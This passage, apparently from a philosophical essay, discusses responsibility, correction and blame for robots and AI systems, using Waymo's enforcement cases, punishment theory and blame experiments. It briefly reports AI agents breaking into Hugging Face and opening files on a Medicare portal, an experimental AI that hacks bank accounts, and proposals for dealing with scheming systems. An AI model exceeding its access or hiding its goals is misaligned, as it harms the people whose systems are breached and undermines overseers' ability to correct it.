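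The notice does not carry a fine. Under the statute, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute what happened. Matthew Raifman, a traffic safety specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Popular Science that the system resembles the regulation of power plants. A plant that pollutes more than its permit allows may receive a notice of violation and eventually have to shut down. Similarly, regulators can add up a robotaxi company's notices when deciding whether to let it keep operating.

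Counting notices suits a robotaxi company better than a small fine for each offence. A single illegal turn is weak evidence about a fleet that drives millions of miles, but the same turn at 40 junctions probably means the software has a fault. The system depends on officers writing the notices and on the company forwarding complaints about itself. It also leaves the regulator to decide how many notices are too many, so the company has a less clear warning than a driver who knows how many points will lose her her licence.

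A regulator can restrict how a company operates without closing it down. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the state can now limit a fleet's size and speed, as well as where and in what weather it operates.

In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo taxis had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had reportedly failed to comply with a police vehicle slowing traffic. Waymo said the encounters in construction zones had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended its freeway service in other states.

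Waymo had already tried to correct its cars' behaviour around roadworks. It stopped using freeways in May, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The DMV will lift its ban only when the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action. A human driver's six-month suspension normally ends after six months, even if the driver is no more patient than before. Regulators can reasonably ask more of a company, because it can test new software thousands of times before using it on the road.

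A ban also has drawbacks. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, and some people who can no longer take a robotaxi on the freeway will drive themselves. Whether they will be safer depends on how they drive and how dangerous the fault is. The ban at least covers only the roads where the DMV thinks Waymo's taxis are an imminent hazard, and the taxis can still use ordinary streets.

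Companies have corrected AI agents without bodies in similar ways. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused training and extended its monitoring. When an agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, a company officer answered to Parliament. Retraining the agent might stop it from doing this again, but an officer can explain why the company gave it so much freedom. The officer can also apologise and make promises on the company's behalf, whereas an apology written by the agent would not commit anyone to anything.

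### When nobody seems to be to blame

In these cases, people could find a company to deal with, but it is less clear that anyone in the company was to blame. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä describe how machine learning threatens both the control and the knowledge that responsibility usually requires. Programmers often cannot predict what a system will do after it has learned, and they are not there to control it when it acts. Adding more people may not help, because the group as a whole may also lack the necessary knowledge and control. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a phrase that goes back to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias.

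Altehenger and Menges think it will become increasingly difficult, and perhaps impossible, to hold a human responsible for the harm done by driverless cars and some medical, financial and military systems. A driverless car, for example, makes dangerous choices in places its makers have never seen. The problem does not arise for every machine. In a passage they quote, List contrasts these systems with a robotic floor cleaner, which can't do much harm, and a train in a tunnel, where the tunnel limits what can happen to the train.

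The school-bus case suggests that a responsibility gap can close quickly. Perhaps nobody at Waymo could have foreseen that a new method of prediction would make cars drive past school buses. If the company had tested the software as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask, nobody may have been to blame for the first violation, which Waymo dates to 22 September. But its engineers identified the fault in October, and the cars kept running while the company prepared and installed the update. By then, people at Waymo knew about the danger and could have kept the cars away from schools. They can be asked why they didn't, though they may have had good reasons.

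Hakli and Mäkelä also seem to require too much knowledge for responsibility. A man who leaves a large, excitable dog alone with a toddler does not know what it will do, but he is to blame if it bites her, because he knew it might do something like that. A company that releases a system it cannot predict has a similar reason to limit where the system goes and to watch it closely. Responsibility gaps will remain for harms that careful people could not have expected even in general terms, but they will be less common than the unpredictability of machine learning suggests.

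Some philosophers argue instead that people and machines working together can form a hybrid agent, and that the machine is partly responsible for what the hybrid does. The Waymo car and the assistant in Michigan look like a good example, since neither would have passed the bus without the other. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if a robot cannot be a moral agent, it cannot be partly responsible either. They seem right. A faulty picture on the assistant's screen could also have contributed to the mistake, but nobody would hold the screen partly responsible.

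### Does a designed robot have its own values?

Hakli and Mäkelä's objection that robots get their goals from engineers would apply even to a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that whether someone acts autonomously depends partly on how she came to have her values. Suppose a neuroscientist secretly operates on a generous woman while she sleeps. She wakes up caring only about money, and that morning she cheats her sister out of an inheritance. She knows what she is doing, thinks it over carefully and does exactly what she wants. Yet it seems unfair to blame her, because someone else gave her these wants without her consent.

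Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots can never be responsible, because their history deprives them of the autonomy that responsibility requires. If the argument is right, making robots more intelligent will not make them responsible, because it would not change where their goals came from.

The comparison is imperfect because the woman had values of her own before the neuroscientist removed them, while a new robot has no earlier values to override. It is more like a baby, who does not choose her genes or her parents. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that a child gradually gets a say in what she values. Her parents teach her to be polite to her grandfather, but at 15 she may decide that he is a bully and stop visiting him. She uses some of the values they gave her to reject others, and once she has done this enough, it is reasonable to call her values her own.

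Søvik thinks a robot could go through something similar. He holds that an agent becomes more responsible as its own history shapes its choices, and concludes that responsibility moves from the designer to the robot as the robot changes itself. When a robot leaves the factory, its choices mostly reflect its designers' decisions, but those decisions explain less of its behaviour the more it revises its own goals.

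Søvik's reply is a good answer to the claim that no designed thing could ever be responsible. If two robots had the same capacities and had revised their values in the same way over 20 years, it would be strange to hold only one of them responsible because engineers had built the other. But the reply is much weaker for robots whose makers still control what they learn.

The Waymo cars are an easy case. A software release caused them to pass school buses, and the company fixed the fault with another release. Even if each car had some capacity to learn, Waymo would still be responsible for this fault, because it did not result from the car's own choices.

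A robot that learns from its own attempts is a harder case. Suppose the delivery company trains its robots on a million simulated deliveries and rewards the successful ones. The robot's values are in a sense the product of its own experience, but the company chose the streets, decided what counted as success and discarded the versions it didn't like. If the robot turns out to give too much weight to punctuality, the company can change the reward and start again. Parents also try to decide what their children learn, but they cannot return a child to an earlier state.

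We therefore need to measure not only how far a machine has changed itself, as Søvik proposes, but also how far someone else can still direct or undo the changes. The company's control is incomplete, because trainers can choose every example and still not know what a model has learned, as the experiments on language models showed. But a company that cannot tell what its training has done has a reason to test the system further before releasing it, and should not escape responsibility because the system surprised it.

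Saying that responsibility *moves* may also be misleading. If two men rob a shop together, one man's guilt does not halve the other's. A robot could become more responsible over the years while the company remained just as responsible for putting it on the street and failing to supervise it. Søvik could accept this with little change to his view, since his main point is that the machine's share can grow.

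### Making an AI system pay

The law can compensate people before philosophers settle this. Under List's proposal to back AI systems with assets or insurance, the woman with the broken wrist could claim from the robot's insurance without proving which engineer made a mistake. Insurers would presumably charge more for robots that often hurt people, which would give owners a reason to buy safer ones.

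The scheme would still influence the owners and manufacturers, not the delivery robot, which doesn't care whether it has an insurance policy. If victims could be paid only from the robot's own fund, a company could put in a small sum, send the robot out and leave victims with nothing once the money ran out. List's proposal would therefore work best as an addition to the company's own liability.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch consider the more radical proposal of convicting an AI system itself when it does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no human has behaved criminally. They argue that this need not be incoherent, and that it could express society's condemnation and deter developers, owners and users who would lose something if a court punished their system.

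Abbott and Sarch nevertheless decide against punishing AI systems, because it would require drastic changes to the law and could have serious drawbacks. They think modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with broader civil liability, would work better. This seems right for robotaxis. If a court convicted the August software release and ordered its deletion, Waymo would lose a program it had already replaced. Limiting where the company may operate gives it a much stronger reason to be careful.

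Other writers propose giving AI systems incentives to cooperate. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein suggest that future systems with their own goals should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs, because a system that could gain from trading with people would have something to lose by attacking them. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris suggest that companies could offer to pay a system that secretly pursues goals they did not intend if it reveals this or does useful work.

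Nobody needs to make the delivery robot such an offer, because its engineers can change what it is rewarded for. The proposals are for systems whose goals people cannot reliably find or change. Those systems would also need goals that last long enough for a later payment to matter to them, which they could have without feeling anything.

A system that understood its position might doubt that it would ever be paid. After promising the money, the company could retrain the system so that it no longer wanted it, or delete the system, which at present could not sue. The legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose are partly meant to solve this problem. But a court that enforced the contract would also have to decide whether the company could still retrain the system, and a right not to be retrained would remove one of the main ways to correct it.

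## Why may a robot be corrected in ways that would wrong a person?

The delivery company may take all 500 of its robots off the streets because one of them broke a woman's wrist, then change their goals and scrap any that still seem dangerous. If a city locked up 500 couriers because one of them had ridden into a man, then drugged them all to make them less impatient, it would wrong every one of them. Much of the difference is that couriers can suffer and the robots can't, but some limits on what people may do to one another don't depend on suffering.

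### Limits on punishment

A court must have proof of guilt before it punishes anyone, partly because punishing an innocent person does so much harm. Suppose that keeping a safe robot off the road for a week costs $200, and that leaving a dangerous one on the road causes $20,000 worth of injuries on average. If *p* is the probability that the robot is dangerous, withdrawing it is cheaper when 20,000*p* > 200(1 − *p*), which is true once *p* is above about 1 per cent. No decent court would imprison a human courier on a 1 per cent chance that he was dangerous, since he could lose years of his life to a mistake.

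Requiring proof also protects people from false accusations. An innocent courier is wronged even if the court fines him only a dollar, because it has condemned him for something he didn't do. A false report about a robot isn't unfair to the robot, though it may be unfair to the engineer who built it, and it leaves the real fault unfixed.

A person's penalty must also fit the wrong. *Rejecting Retributivism* (Caruso 2023) gives the retributivist reason: wrongdoers without an excuse deserve punishment in proportion to what they did. Forward-looking theorists can argue instead that nobody should bear more hardship than a good purpose requires. Neither reason applies to a robot that cannot undergo hardship. Scrapping such a robot for crushing a few tulips would be wasteful but not cruel. Its correction should fit the fault, whatever the harm. A robot that narrowly missed a child because it can't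 recognise children needs more work than one that broke someone's wrist when a kerb collapsed under it.

Søvik suggests that victims might feel some recognition if a robot that had hurt them had to pay them, work for them or be destroyed. These penalties would again need to be proportionate, but for the owner's sake rather than the robot's. The woman with the broken wrist can reasonably claim her lost wages from the company, but she can't demand that it destroy its whole fleet.

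Young children and people with severe mental illness are exempt from punishment because it seems unfair to condemn someone who could not understand or control their actions. The minimum age for punishment varies widely and is 10 in England and Wales, although Søvik says that most countries require people to be over 15, since they need time to learn right from wrong. He thinks no such limit applies to "punishing" a robot, because this is only training.

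Parents also correct children who are too young to be responsible, but they may not use every method that works. If a father shut his two-year-old in a dark cupboard every time she hit her brother, she might well stop hitting him. The father could truthfully call this training, but it would still be abuse, so a response is not acceptable just because it is training. Søvik's point holds for robots because the training does them no harm.

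Exempting a person from punishment doesn't allow others to treat him however they like. If a man attacks a stranger during a psychotic episode, a hospital may detain him, but it must feed him, treat him kindly and keep checking whether he needs to stay. He has a claim to this care because he can suffer and has a life of his own, and he would have that claim even if he could never be responsible for anything. A non-conscious robot that can't be responsible has no similar claim.

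Finally, the state may not use someone merely to deter others. Douglas (2014), in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, says that most people find it abhorrent to imprison someone known to be innocent, even if this would prevent many serious crimes. Vargas answered such cases by arguing that influencing the guilty is the best general strategy. The more common explanation comes from Kant, who held that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. If the state imprisoned an innocent courier for five years to deter other people, it couldn't justify this to him, because he has his own plans for those years.

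Engineers treat robots merely as means all the time. They may drive a faultless robot into a wall to learn how to build a better bumper. But if a company publicly crushed a faultless robot to distract from its managers' negligence, it would wrong the people it deceived.

One objection is that scrapping a robot frustrates its desires, which Altehenger and Menges count as a possible harm. If they are right, all these limits would apply to robots to some extent. But it is hard to see why the frustration should matter if there is nobody who minds it. A chess program has the goal of winning, but switching it off mid-game doesn't seem to make anything worse for it.

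### Medical correction

The company's engineers need only an afternoon to reduce the weight its robots give to punctuality, and nobody would think to ask the robots' permission. Doing something similar to a person is controversial, but some states already do it. *Neuroscience, Criminal Sentencing, and Human Rights* (Shaw, 2022) reports that various jurisdictions give sex offenders drugs that suppress testosterone and so weaken sexual thoughts and desires, and that some make this a condition of parole. The evidence that the drugs prevent crime is not robust, although some studies suggest that they help certain offenders more than psychological therapy does. Researchers are also investigating whether drugs might reduce aggression and whether magnetic stimulation of the brain might increase empathy.

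Most people who write about such treatment assume that the state needs the offender's valid consent, but they disagree about whether a prisoner can give it when the alternative is staying in prison. Douglas asks whether the state needs consent at all. He compares an injection with "minimal incarceration", an imagined form of prison that severely restricts people's movement and company but is no more dangerous than life outside. The state can put a burglar in such a prison without his consent, but putting his innocent neighbour there would violate her rights. So the burglar's crime must have weakened his rights to move about and to see whom he likes. Douglas wonders why it should not also have weakened his right not to be injected.

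Douglas doubts that the right to control one's own body is harder to lose than the right to move freely. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, do seem to survive any crime, but he finds no good reason to include the right to refuse a safe injection among them. He imagines two women infected with a new strain of Ebola. Jill will infect others unless she spends three months in quarantine, and Jane will do so unless she has an injection, which won't cure her. Both refuse. Douglas thinks it is not clear that the authorities would need a graver threat to justify injecting Jane than confining Jill.

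He also doubts that an injection is usually more harmful than prison, which can end a career or a marriage. Many people have vaccinations that are compulsory or hard to avoid, and there is little sign that this distresses them as much as prison would.

*Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* notes that many jurisdictions allow quarantine without consent but often prohibit medical treatment without it. This may be because they give more weight to control over one's body than to freedom of movement. The paper questions that ranking, since people need to move about and meet to keep up the relationships they value most.

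In reply to Douglas, Shaw described Joe, a man who lives in a remote cottage and sometimes loses consciousness at the wheel. Forbidding him to drive seems better than forcibly giving him a drug that would keep him awake. Douglas (2016), in *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity*, agrees, but says that a driving ban is much less serious than prison and may not violate any right, because a right to move about does not include a right to use a car. This answer is fair, because if the alternative to the drug were three months in a cell, many people would want Joe to have the drug.

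Barn (2016), in *Can Medical Interventions Serve as ‘Criminal Rehabilitation’?*, points out that Douglas's argument depends on prison being justifiable. Someone who doubts this could conclude that the state should neither imprison people nor inject them. Douglas defends only injections, not major surgery, and he allows that there may be other reasons against making injections compulsory.

### Mental integrity

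Douglas thinks his opponents would do better to appeal to the mind than to the body. Jane is injected to stop a virus from spreading, whereas a burglar would be injected to change how he thinks or what he wants. On Shaw's account, people have a right to mental integrity, which others infringe by intentionally interfering with their mental states by non-rational means. This is wrong because it disrespects a person's rational agency, and it can be wrong even if the person doesn't suffer. Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, gives the example of secretly passing small electric currents through people's brains to make them happier. They might enjoy the result, but most people would think that whoever did it had wronged them.

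Many writers explain this difference by how much control an influence leaves a person. A woman can question an argument before it changes her mind, but not a drug in her bloodstream. Critics such as Neil Levy reply that ordinary influences also bypass people's judgement. The University of Oxford research project *Ethics of Behavioural Influence and Prediction* mentions endless newsfeeds, alongside drugs and brain stimulation, as influences that do not work through people's capacity to respond to reasons.

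Ligthart deals with this by treating control as a matter of degree. He proposes that any significant interference with someone's mind without consent, including frightening them with threats, infringes the right to mental integrity. The less control the interference leaves the person, the stronger the justification it needs. On his proposal, the right can still give way to other interests, such as preventing crime, so it is a strong reason against compulsory drugs but does not rule them out in every case.

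Prison affects the mind too. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* reports that people consider it less of a threat than intervention in the brain because it works less directly. But its effects can be terrible. Shaw cites a study of 24 high-income countries in which the suicide rate was three times higher among male prisoners than among men in general, and nine times higher among female prisoners than among women in general. David Birks and Alena Buyx argue that a moral difference remains, because the state intends the changes that a drug makes but only foresees the damage that prison does. Shaw doubts that this difference matters much when the damage is equally severe. She seems right, because a prisoner who becomes suicidal has little reason to care that nobody intended it.

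Shaw thinks the state should look for methods that do less damage to people's minds and, where possible, let offenders choose between prison and rehabilitation. She doesn't conclude that the state may use drugs as freely as it uses prison. Kirchmair (2019), in *Objections to Coercive Neurocorrectives for Criminal Offenders*, objects more firmly to compulsion and thinks offenders' human rights should come first. Douglas has since taken up the idea of mental integrity, and in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) give reasons for the law to recognise it.

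### Why people get reasons

Correcting people by giving them reasons allows for the possibility that the correctors are mistaken. Suppose a man is in prison for refusing to fight in a war he thinks unjust. If officials argue with him, he may convince them that he is right. A drug that made him obedient would stop his objections whether or not he was right, and the officials would lose a chance to find out.

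Giving an offender reasons can also teach him something that a drug cannot. A burglar who realises how frightened his victim was may see that defrauding her would be wrong as well. If a drug only makes him less impulsive, he may burgle fewer houses without changing his mind about burglary, and he may start again when he stops taking the drug. Theorists such as Vargas and McGeer therefore have their own reason to prefer persuasion. Prison doesn't give the burglar reasons either, but it usually leaves him able to consider them.

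Some of this applies to robots. If the delivery robot was hurrying because it was carrying insulin, the engineers should know that before they reduce the weight it gives to punctuality. Failing to find out would be a mistake in managing deliveries, but it wouldn't insult the robot. The engineers chose that weight, and the robot never formed an opinion of its own about how much punctuality matters.

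Semler thinks a robot could respond to moral reasons without being conscious. Such a robot would be a harder case. If engineers rewrote its goals without consulting it, they would bypass its rational agency. Its inability to feel would not be enough to justify this, because Shaw's objection doesn't depend on suffering.

Control over one's own mind seems to matter because someone has to live with the result. A man who woke up with different loyalties might find his marriage or his work unbearable, or might be content with a life he would once have despised. The robot would experience nothing like this. Anyone who thinks rational agency deserves respect wherever it occurs should object to what these engineers did, but that view seems less plausible. The engineers would still be foolish to rewrite the robot without listening to its reasons, which might be better than theirs.

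### Confining people without blaming them

Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso think the state should treat dangerous people in a way that sounds closer to how companies treat robots. They deny that people have the kind of free will that basic desert requires. Their *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism* asks what giving up belief in free will would mean for personal relationships, morality and the law. For criminal law, they propose the quarantine model, under which the state may confine a violent man for the same reason it may confine Jill. She doesn't deserve to lose her freedom, but other people have a right to protect themselves, though they may restrict her only as far as safety requires.

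In *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, Caruso responds to the worry that denying free will leaves no acceptable way to deal with crime. He would combine confinement with rehabilitation and changes to the social conditions that lead people to commit crimes, much as public health officials isolate the sick but also supply clean water.

Under this model, a sentence could differ greatly from what most people think a crime deserves. A woman who kills her husband after 20 years of beatings may be no danger to anyone else, so the state would have little reason to confine her. A man who repeatedly robs people in the street might spend longer in confinement than he would today. The courier who broke a man's wrist would probably keep his freedom but have to stay off pavements.

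California's freeway ban on Waymo works similarly. It covers only the roads where officials see a danger, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the taxis deserve it.

The resemblance is also worrying. Waymo corrected its whole fleet, including any taxis that had never passed a school bus illegally. If danger is enough to justify confinement, the state could apparently confine a man who is likely to attack someone but has not yet done so. Caruso replies to this objection, among others, in *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons*. The rule that the state must use the least restrictive means gives the man some protection, because predictions of violence are unreliable and supervision or treatment may be enough. But it would protect him less if predictions improved. Someone who believes in desert can object to confining him however good the predictions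 are, because he has not done anything.

Michael Corrado also starts from the presumption that nobody deserves punishment, but he objects that the quarantine model gives officials dangerously wide discretion. Someone in quarantine is held until officials decide he is safe, so unlike a prisoner with a fixed sentence, he doesn't know when he will get out. Lemos explains in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections* that Corrado developed the corrections model to avoid what he sees as the flaws in quarantine. The concern about open-ended detention doesn't apply to a non-conscious robot, which can't worry about when it will be released.

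Even if we set desert aside, the state must consider what confinement is like for Jill. It should give her a decent room, let her talk to her family and release her as soon as it safely can. The delivery company can keep its non-conscious robots switched off in a dark warehouse. It should choose whichever correction burdens people least and scrap a robot if a new one is cheaper than a repair, but a public health official may not decide how to treat Jill that way.

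People in quarantine can still discuss what they did. Gogoshin lists Pereboom among the philosophers who defend a forward-looking notion of responsibility, which does not require basic desert. Someone could therefore tell a violent man why it was wrong to attack his neighbour, and listen to his answer, without thinking he deserves to suffer.

But the quarantine model doesn't by itself require the state to rely on such conversations. If an injection would make the man safe within a week, the rule about the least restrictive means might seem to favour it over years of confinement. Whether it does depends on how serious it is to change someone's mind without his consent. The comparison with Jill can't settle this, because quarantine isn't meant to change her mind. To clearly separate how people may be treated from how robots may be, Pereboom and Caruso would need something like a right to mental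 integrity.

### If robots might feel something

All of this assumes that robots feel nothing. As of October 2026, there is no accepted test for whether an AI system is conscious. Researchers usually look for the features that matter in scientific theories of human consciousness. Using this method, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with the relevant features.

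In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a paper on a workspace-like structure in language models. The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for such things as memory, reasoning and speech. Such a structure in a machine is relevant to access consciousness, but it does not show that the machine experiences anything. A supporter of the theory might now think it somewhat more likely that language models feel something, while someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue has no reason to change her mind. The text that models produce about their feelings is also weak evidence, because they were trained on the writing of people who have feelings.

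Some people think we should take precautions because of this uncertainty. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Anthropic took smaller steps in 2025. It gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and it promised to keep the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so that retiring a model need not mean deleting it.

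Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued against such measures in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025). He sees no evidence that present systems are conscious, and fears that treating them as if they might be will encourage people to believe that they are and to demand rights for them. Precautions could also fail to help, because nobody knows what would be good or bad for a conscious machine. A drop in the delivery robot's reward might hurt, or it might feel like nothing. The most serious objection is that concern for AI agents' welfare could cause a fatal delay when people need to stop them immediately, such as when they break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

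These objections are much stronger against some precautions than against others. Storing a copy of a retired model is cheap and doesn't stop anyone from switching it off, but a ban on retraining could stop people from making a dangerous robot safe. Even if a robot could suffer, switching it off need not be like imprisoning it. Jill has to live through her three months in quarantine, but a robot presumably experiences nothing while it is off, and its owners can switch it on again.

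Training would be harder to defend if penalties hurt the robot. A company that put it through a million simulated deliveries could be making it suffer enormously just to get parcels delivered on time. Its engineers would then have to ask, as parents and courts do, whether the robot could learn the same lesson with less pain.

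## What happens when people blame robots as they blame one another?

People whom a robot has hurt or cheated will react before philosophers agree on whether robots are fitting targets of blame. In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues published an early experiment on such reactions. Each of 40 undergraduates spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot, and played a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize. Robovie then wrongly announced that the student had not found enough objects to win.

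In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more accountable than a vending machine. In later studies, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms, according to *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021).

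Kahn's students had really lost something. In most later experiments, people have only read a vignette, a short story about a robot, and rated how much blame the robot deserves.

### What the robot knew

Stuart and Kneer suspected that people blame robots because they think robots can have a guilty state of mind, such as knowingly taking a risk. They asked 513 Americans to read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions a dry season left many local people seriously ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

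People thought the act was about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a man, a company or a robot. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered much more, and people were about as willing to say the robot knew as to say the man did. Stuart and Kneer also offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants did not favour these for the robot, which Stuart and Kneer take as evidence that participants meant "knew" literally.

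This evidence is weaker than it looks because participants rated each wording separately and could agree with all of them. Someone may say that the delivery robot knows where the flowers are without having a view on whether the robot has a mind.

When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the man or the company. More surprisingly, they blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain prevented any harm, although people usually blame humans more for worse outcomes. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when someone has been hurt, people want a human to answer for it and so play down the robot's part.

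The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078), so other researchers need to repeat the experiment. If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone who wants to train robots with ordinary blame. If the delivery robot lost 3 points from people's complaints for nearly hitting someone but only 2 for hitting her, it could learn to hit her. Stuart and Kneer warn that a system could learn from such feedback to prefer the greater risk of harm.

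In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart describe a related experiment in which they varied what the robot could understand. All 347 participants read that Jarvis, now always a robot, was aware of a 20 per cent chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater. The simplest Jarvis had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more capable Jarvis had these concepts too, and could work out what people were thinking. The most capable also had something like emotions, and had learned "distress" by associating it with a low battery or an overheating motor.

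People blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, but the imitation emotions made no detectable difference. So participants seem to have cared whether the robot understood what harm was, which is closer to Semler's view of responsibility than to Véliz's. But they may not have believed that an overheating motor has anything to do with distress.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, found that people can blame a machine more for an accident simply because it is called a robot. Their 145 participants each read about eight accidents, including one in which a metal rod went through the shoulder of a worker in a car factory. Half the stories attributed the accident to "an autonomous robot" and half to "a machine", but the descriptions were otherwise identical. On a seven-point scale, people blamed the robots about 0.3 points more, apparently because they thought robots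 were better able to plan and control their actions.

A second study with 143 people produced a similar result. The participants thought robots and machines were equally incapable of feeling anything, and still blamed the robots more. People evidently don't have to believe a robot is conscious to blame it. The effect is small, though, and may reflect how people react to the word "robot" more than how they would treat a particular machine.

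### A robot that feels ashamed

Even if people can blame a robot without thinking that it feels anything, they might treat it differently if it seemed sorry. *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao said that it had been inspecting the rails in a coal mine when a runaway train approached with four miners on board. It could have switched the train to a side track, killing one miner instead, but it did nothing and the four died. One version of Nao reported this flatly, while the other looked down, its eyes glowing blue, and said that it felt guilty and ashamed.

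The researchers showed videos of Nao to 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people online, and another 106 people in the Netherlands met it in a laboratory. Nao's show of emotion made people think it was more capable of feeling. It also made them think Nao was better at things like planning and remembering, although its story and decision were the same either way.

The title of the paper suggests that people wanted to punish Nao without blaming it, but the average ratings don't support this. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Americans gave Nao 3.1 for blame and 2.6 for punishment, and Dutch participants online gave it 2.6 and 2.2. Lee and colleagues rely instead on statistical models that used people's beliefs about Nao's mind to predict their ratings. Online, these models predicted punishment better than chance, but not blame. In the laboratory, they predicted neither better than chance.

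Lee and colleagues suggest that people may punish a robot because it seems unable to feel, but their results are mixed. After controlling for whether the Americans would themselves have switched the train, they found that those who thought Nao *more* capable of feeling wanted more punishment. A company would therefore be rash to have its robots apologize in a sad voice in the hope of calming the people they harm. The apology would also be misleading if the robot felt nothing.

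In the laboratory, people who became angrier or more disgusted during the session tended to give Nao more blame and punishment. This is roughly what Strawson would expect, although it does not show that the anger came before the blame.

### Wanting punishment that won't work

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, reports two studies with 3,559 people in total. Participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots that had caused harm, even though they did not attribute mental states to them. But they did not believe that punishment would deter the systems or give them what they deserved. They were also unwilling to let the systems own assets, so the systems could not have paid fines.

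These answers may be consistent. People may want to punish a robot without expecting it to improve, just as someone might kick a door after trapping her finger in it. They may also want an official to declare that the victim was wronged, and may have chosen "punishment" because the survey offered no better way to say so. In either case, the answers give a forward-looking theorist no reason to punish the robot itself. They are some evidence for Danaher's worry that people will want retribution when there is no suitable target for it.

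### Do the makers get less blame?

Altehenger and Menges conceded that people who blame a robot may forget about the company behind it. The experiments have produced conflicting results on how often this happens.

Dawtry and Callan also asked their first participants how much they blamed the manager responsible for the workers' safety. They blamed the manager almost equally whether the accident involved a robot or a machine. In a third study, 282 people read about a military robot that fired its machine gun during a raid, after which a civilian girl died. People blamed a sophisticated robot more than a simple one (3.5 out of 7, compared with 3.0). But they blamed the commanding officer equally in both cases (5.0), and their blame for the robot's operator did not differ significantly (4.7 with the sophisticated robot and 4.9 with the simple one).

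These participants could blame the robot more without blaming anyone else less, so they did not treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided. Similarly, people who learn about a burglar's past can think him guiltier without changing their minds about his accomplice.

In three studies reported in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), 628 people judged cases from driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted independently. They blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

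The two results may be compatible. If a driverless car goes through a red light and hits another car, its fault is a good reason to blame the other driver less. But a safety manager's job is to protect workers from whatever equipment the factory uses. A company that sends out a delivery robot is more like the manager than like the other driver.

Kneer and Stuart concluded that people shift blame from a company to its robot as the robot becomes more sophisticated. The change in how much people blamed the farming company was not quite significant (p = 0.055), but they thought it significantly more wrong of the company to use the simplest robot. They may have thought so because it is more reckless to put a robot that has no concept of pollution in charge of fertiliser, rather than because a more sophisticated robot takes over some of the company's blame.

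In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to rate, out of 100, how much they blamed an AI system that hacked bank accounts and how much they blamed its user. When the user had only told the system to make money and it chose to hack the accounts itself, participants gave the system about 74 and the user about 50. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, they gave the user 87 and the system 47.

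Adding the developer to the story made people judge the user less harshly but hardly changed their view of the AI system. Although the developer was two steps away from the crime, people saw it as a major cause of the losses, both when it had skipped safety tests and when it had ignored a test showing that the system could attack banks.

In another, more worrying version, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from about 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. The two figures come from separate groups of people, but the drop is large. If companies benefit in the same way, a lawyer could help a client just by describing its product as a long chain of components.

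### Poisonous mushrooms

People have a motive to blame a machine when they might otherwise have to blame themselves. Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues, in *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), looked for this scapegoating in two studies with 911 people. Participants sorted photographs of mushrooms into edible and inedible with help from an AI app. They then imagined trusting the app about a mushroom and giving the mushroom to a friend, who was poisoned.

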